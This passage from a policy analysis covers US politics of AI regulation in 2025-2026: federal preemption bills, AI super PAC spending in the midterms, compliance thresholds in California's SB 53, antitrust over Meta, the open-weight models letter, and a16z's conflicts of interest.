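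This was a much smaller request than the ten-year moratorium, and it came with federal rules. Safety advocates still thought it preempted too much in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged that its preemption would leave the country worse off than no law.

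Obernolte and Trahan made concessions in a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on July 23. Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would override new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and would generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation. This is close to what OpenAI had asked for in March 2025, except that the federal duties would be compulsory.

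In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on their own bill in September. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for a federal floor, meaning minimum standards that states could exceed. A floor would give the companies almost nothing they wanted from preemption, since California could still set stricter rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October 9 the Senate bill looked far from a deal, and that some Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill through between the election and the start of the new Congress.

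### The campaign money

While Congress argued, people in both camps were funding a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network is the most concrete example of the alliance between the two camps, though the Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's.

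In September 2025 Meta launched its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to back state candidates from both parties. A Republican operative and a Democratic consulting firm ran it. Meta had already announced a separate committee for California. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), the company thought Washington was unlikely to pass much tech regulation and that state legislatures were now the bigger problem. PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported that Meta also spent $518,000 that spring lobbying against tech bills. Six months before the launch, state law had been a minor theme of Meta's letter to the White House.

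Public First, a network with significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and opposed the committee, which the president of Anthropic's main rival was funding.

The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. In the June 2026 primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the spending advantage, and other state legislators will have noticed. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

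### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That figure includes both networks but not Meta's spending on state races.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending there can earn a future legislator's goodwill but doesn't change who wins, so the network's overall win rate is weak evidence that its money affected results. Its major investment in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

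*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of that was crypto money, so the figures are only a rough guide to how AI's backers did.

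The evidence does not support blaming AI money for these candidates' defeats. Democrats won almost all the close races, which *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes to the Iran war and rising costs. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), so a Democratic wave was always going to make their results look bad. Other rich donors did badly too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) lists Musk's losing candidate in Texas and two billionaires who lost their own races.

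Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those whom Public First supported because they wanted more regulation. If voters had punished candidates for taking money from the industry's anti-regulation side, Public First's Republicans should have done better than the other network's. A proper test would compare similar candidates in similar districts with and without the money, but such pairs are hard to find because of how the networks chose their races. Some of the candidates might have lost by more without the help.

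There is better evidence that voters disliked data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night, and those measures, unlike a Senate race, put the question to them directly. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in key races. But someone can object to a data centre because of power bills or noise and have no view on whether California should regulate AI models.

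### The alliance loosens

The backers had doubts before the vote. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. That month Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics, facing a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left.

OpenAI had also changed its approach to the states. It asked California to strengthen an AI law it had previously fought, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep states out of AI regulation. The request is more consistent with what Lehane wrote in 2025, when OpenAI was willing to accept oversight if it could deal with one regulator. A company that expects to be regulated anyway may prefer a strong California law that other states copy over several different state laws. Brockman's position had become awkward because he was funding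 a campaign against state rules and had also signed the White House Accord on safety on behalf of OpenAI.

By early December the argument in Congress had moved a long way from the moratorium. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

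- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
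- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has dropped the preemption that was in the July version, and Obernolte has not put his name to the new one.

None of these bills is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, under a president who can veto it.

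## Where start-ups' interests and the large firms' interests conflict

In January 2025 Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, a large trade group, rejected the idea of a split between Big Tech and Little Tech. "They agree on everything," he said, apart from some extremely narrow areas, according to Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*. The joint campaign against state AI laws supports his claim, though his group represents companies of all sizes, which gave him a reason to play down their differences. But start-ups and large firms have conflicting interests over regulation, mergers and the free release of AI models, and a16z has invested on both sides.

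### Who pays for compliance

a16z's case against state laws depends on fixed costs. To take an invented example, suppose an AI law costs every developer $1 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up taking in $5 million, and 0.0005% for a company taking in $200 billion. Relative to its size, the start-up pays 40,000 times as much, and the large company may even gain if the law drives small rivals out.

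If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing and the large company would still pay $1 million. No company that had to comply would pay more than 0.2% of its revenue. A legislator can therefore accept a16z's whole argument about unequal costs and still support the law.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models enacted in September 2025, covers only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Lawmakers first set that threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

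The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 House draft, used the same computing threshold. It also exempted frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

| Developer | SB 53 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| Model above the line, revenue up to $50 million | Short report on each new model; notice of serious safety incidents | No frontier duties |
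| Model above the line, revenue of $50 million to $500 million | Same as the row above | Report on each new model; notice of serious safety incidents |
| Model above the line, revenue over $500 million | Also a public plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of risk assessments | Also a public risk plan and an outside audit every six months |

A typical start-up would never reach SB 53's computing threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, cites expert estimates that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. The White House Accord does not apply to small companies either, since all six of its signatories are large. The Little Tech argument is therefore weakest against frontier laws, the state laws that the large AI firms most wanted to get rid of.

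Start-ups' case for preempting state AI laws is stronger when those laws govern how companies use AI. A company with ten employees that sells hiring software may have to follow a state's rules on automated decisions even if it has never trained a model. The June draft would not have helped that company much. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advised companies that many state duties on AI deployment, including those on employment and privacy, would survive. The 2025 moratorium would have helped the company far more because it covered laws on use.

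a16z's own formula, regulating harmful uses of AI and not its development, fits this problem badly. In Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a podcast episode, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said that governments should enforce existing law first, on fraud and civil rights for example, and write narrow new rules only where they found gaps. This would keep the number of new laws down. But most AI start-ups use models and do not train large ones, so a state that followed his advice would still put its rules where most start-ups work.

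The exemptions may also shrink. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires reports only on models above that threshold, so it can miss a very capable model from a very large company.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change would probably affect the company more than most competitors because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently.

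If California lowered the compute threshold for everyone, a training run costing perhaps $10 million could bring a start-up under SB 53, though the revenue test would still exempt it from the heaviest duties. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and according to its preamble, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. a16z's fear that the rules will be extended to smaller companies is therefore reasonable, but it is a reason to keep the revenue test rather than preempt the law.

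### Antitrust

Y Combinator and a16z set up the American Innovators Network together, but they disagree about antitrust. On April 2, 2025, the day Axios reported the network's launch, Y Combinator held a "Little Tech Competition Summit" in Washington. The speakers included Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and his Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also spoke and praised Khan's work. The day before, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, told a Senate committee that Apple's "monopolistic control" kept its customers from the best AI, citing Siri as his example.

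a16z had complained in *The Little Tech Agenda* that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups. David Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF that this amounted to arguing for "the right for Big Tech to take over Little Tech firms". He thought the purpose was to give venture capitalists a profitable way out of their investments.

Venture investors can profit greatly when a large firm buys a start-up. a16z put $250,000 into the company behind Instagram and received $78 million when Facebook bought it in 2012. Founders who hope to sell to Meta benefit when regulators approve such deals, while founders who hope to compete with Meta are worse off because it can buy its strongest challengers. No antitrust policy is therefore simply "pro-start-up". Y Combinator supports enforcement even though it also makes money when large companies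 buy its start-ups.

The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost. On November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved Meta was a monopolist. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the law the FTC used allows a court to stop only a current or imminent violation. The agency therefore had to show that Meta still had monopoly power, not just that it had in the past. Boasberg found that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026).

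The Federal Trade Commission announced an appeal on January 20, 2026. In May it argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The case was still before the appeals court in Washington, D.C., in late August, when the Washington Legal Foundation announced a brief supporting Meta (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026).

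If the ruling stands, large companies will have less to fear from buying start-ups. An antitrust case takes years to reach trial, and by then new competitors may have appeared, as TikTok did. That would suit a16z as a seller of companies, but not the founders for whom Y Combinator held its conference.

### Open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models divided the industry differently. In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, which had become popular with American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the laboratories that made the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

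On July 24, 25 companies, investors and non-profits published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort in public, though Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. The first signatories included a16z, Y Combinator and their American Innovators Network from the start-up camp, and Meta and Microsoft from the large firms. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.

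The conflict comes mostly from how the companies make money. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and free alternatives could force their prices down. A start-up that builds on a closed model pays the developer for each use, and the developer may launch a competing product. The start-up can run and modify a model itself if the weights are open.

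The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It gives small companies a cheap way to catch up, which is why the companies that own the best closed models want to limit it.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Amazon. The letter did not commit anyone to release a model, so OpenAI could sign it and keep selling closed models while avoiding looking like an opponent of start-ups.

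Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to refuse to endorse the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that he agreed with the letter about competition and customer control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them.

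Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups. Critics suspected a commercial motive. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who had not signed was "far more interesting than who did", as The Next Web reported. The suspicion is fair because Anthropic sells closed models, but OpenAI also sells them and it signed. Amodei also opposed the proposed ban on American companies using Chinese models, arguing that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His opposition is some evidence that his safety argument was sincere.

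Mandatory tests could still hurt start-ups that release no models of their own. If a large open model failed a test and its developer withheld the weights, everyone who had hoped to build on it would lose a cheap option.

### Who owns what

Marc Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. In June 2026 Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, was still citing Andreessen's seat on the board as a reason to doubt the Little Tech campaign. Directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, so Andreessen has owed that duty to Meta while speaking for start-ups that might want to replace the company.

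a16z owns shares in OpenAI, and in 2024 it invested in Musk's xAI. In 2025 it led the $2 billion first funding round of Thinking Machines, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Some of its companies are therefore large, though still smaller than Google. The label "start-up" is loose enough that Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic "the world's most valuable startup".

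These holdings matter because a small share of a huge company can be worth more than large shares of many small ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a venture firm owns 0.1% of a company worth $500 billion and 20% of each of fifty start-ups, each worth $10 million. Its stake in the big company is worth $500 million, and its start-up stakes are worth $100 million in total. A law that raised the big company's value by 10% and cut the start-ups' value by 30% would leave the firm $20 million richer.

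This doesn't prove that a16z favours its largest holdings. A venture firm also depends on finding the next very successful start-up, and a market closed to newcomers would ruin that business. The open-weights letter is a useful test because OpenAI's commercial interest differed from the start-ups' interest. a16z signed the letter on the first day and OpenAI did not. But a16z had other investments that stood to gain, including the open-weight developer Mistral, another of the first signatories.

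Masnick doubts that policy was the main reason Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. His Techdirt article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), published just after the administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, revisits the 2024 episode in which they endorsed him. They complained that Biden would not meet them and that his securities regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner at his golf club. Masnick concluded that they wanted access and power.

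The quotations show that access mattered a great deal to both men, but they are weaker evidence that the policy complaints were a pretext. Andreessen and Horowitz had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had some access, and people usually seek meetings with a president because they want something from him.

In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2024) gave a simpler explanation, that a16z spends money on politics to raise the value of its portfolio. By his account, it wants light rules for crypto and AI because it has invested in both, and government contracts because its companies sell to the government. He argued that it opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with those companies, and is happy to sell to it otherwise. This explanation fits a16z's positions on tax, crypto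 and mergers well, but it does not settle whether the policies are good, since a rule that enriches a16z may also help founders who have never taken its money. Karpf also expected the slogan to fail and a16z to replace it before 2026, but it was still in use nine months later, when Khan and Ferguson spoke at Y Combinator's conference.

Perault answered a version of this criticism in February 2025. "Our firm's not asking for a handout for small companies," he told the Technology Policy Institute. He said a16z wanted start-ups to be able to compete although the odds were against them, and that most of the companies it backs fail. He feared a "regulated monopoly", in which a few companies have the exclusive right to build AI. He acknowledged that a16z also invests in later-stage companies with lawyers and policy staff, but thought they were still different from Google or Meta, where he had worked.

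His answer addresses subsidies better than conflicts of interest. A firm that asks for no handout can still choose which start-up causes to fight for. a16z has fought hard over state AI laws, where its interests and the large firms' mostly coincide, but it has not fought as hard for antitrust cases against Meta, where they conflict.

### The MAGA critics

Some of Trump's supporters see little point in separating Big Tech from Little Tech. In November 2026 Huang resigned as head of Nvidia amid a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. *The right's battle to pull Trump away from Big Tech* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon and Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, used the scandal to argue against Trump's ties to the industry. Bannon wanted to cut off all chip sales to China. Other conservatives hoped the scandal would change who has influence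 with Trump for the rest of his presidency.

Bannon was willing to appear at a Little Tech conference when the subject was breaking up monopolies, but the distinction between start-ups and large firms is much less useful to him on chips and data centres. It makes little difference to someone who wants less AI built whether a start-up or an incumbent builds it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, oversaw looser chip exports, and Nvidia, one of the world's largest companies, profited from the sales. The conservatives in Curi's report also read the midterms as proof that voters dislike AI and data centres and think Silicon Valley has too much power.

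Trump was not persuaded, at least at first. He backed away from a suggestion that Huang might join him on a trip to China, but after the resignation he called him a "Legend".
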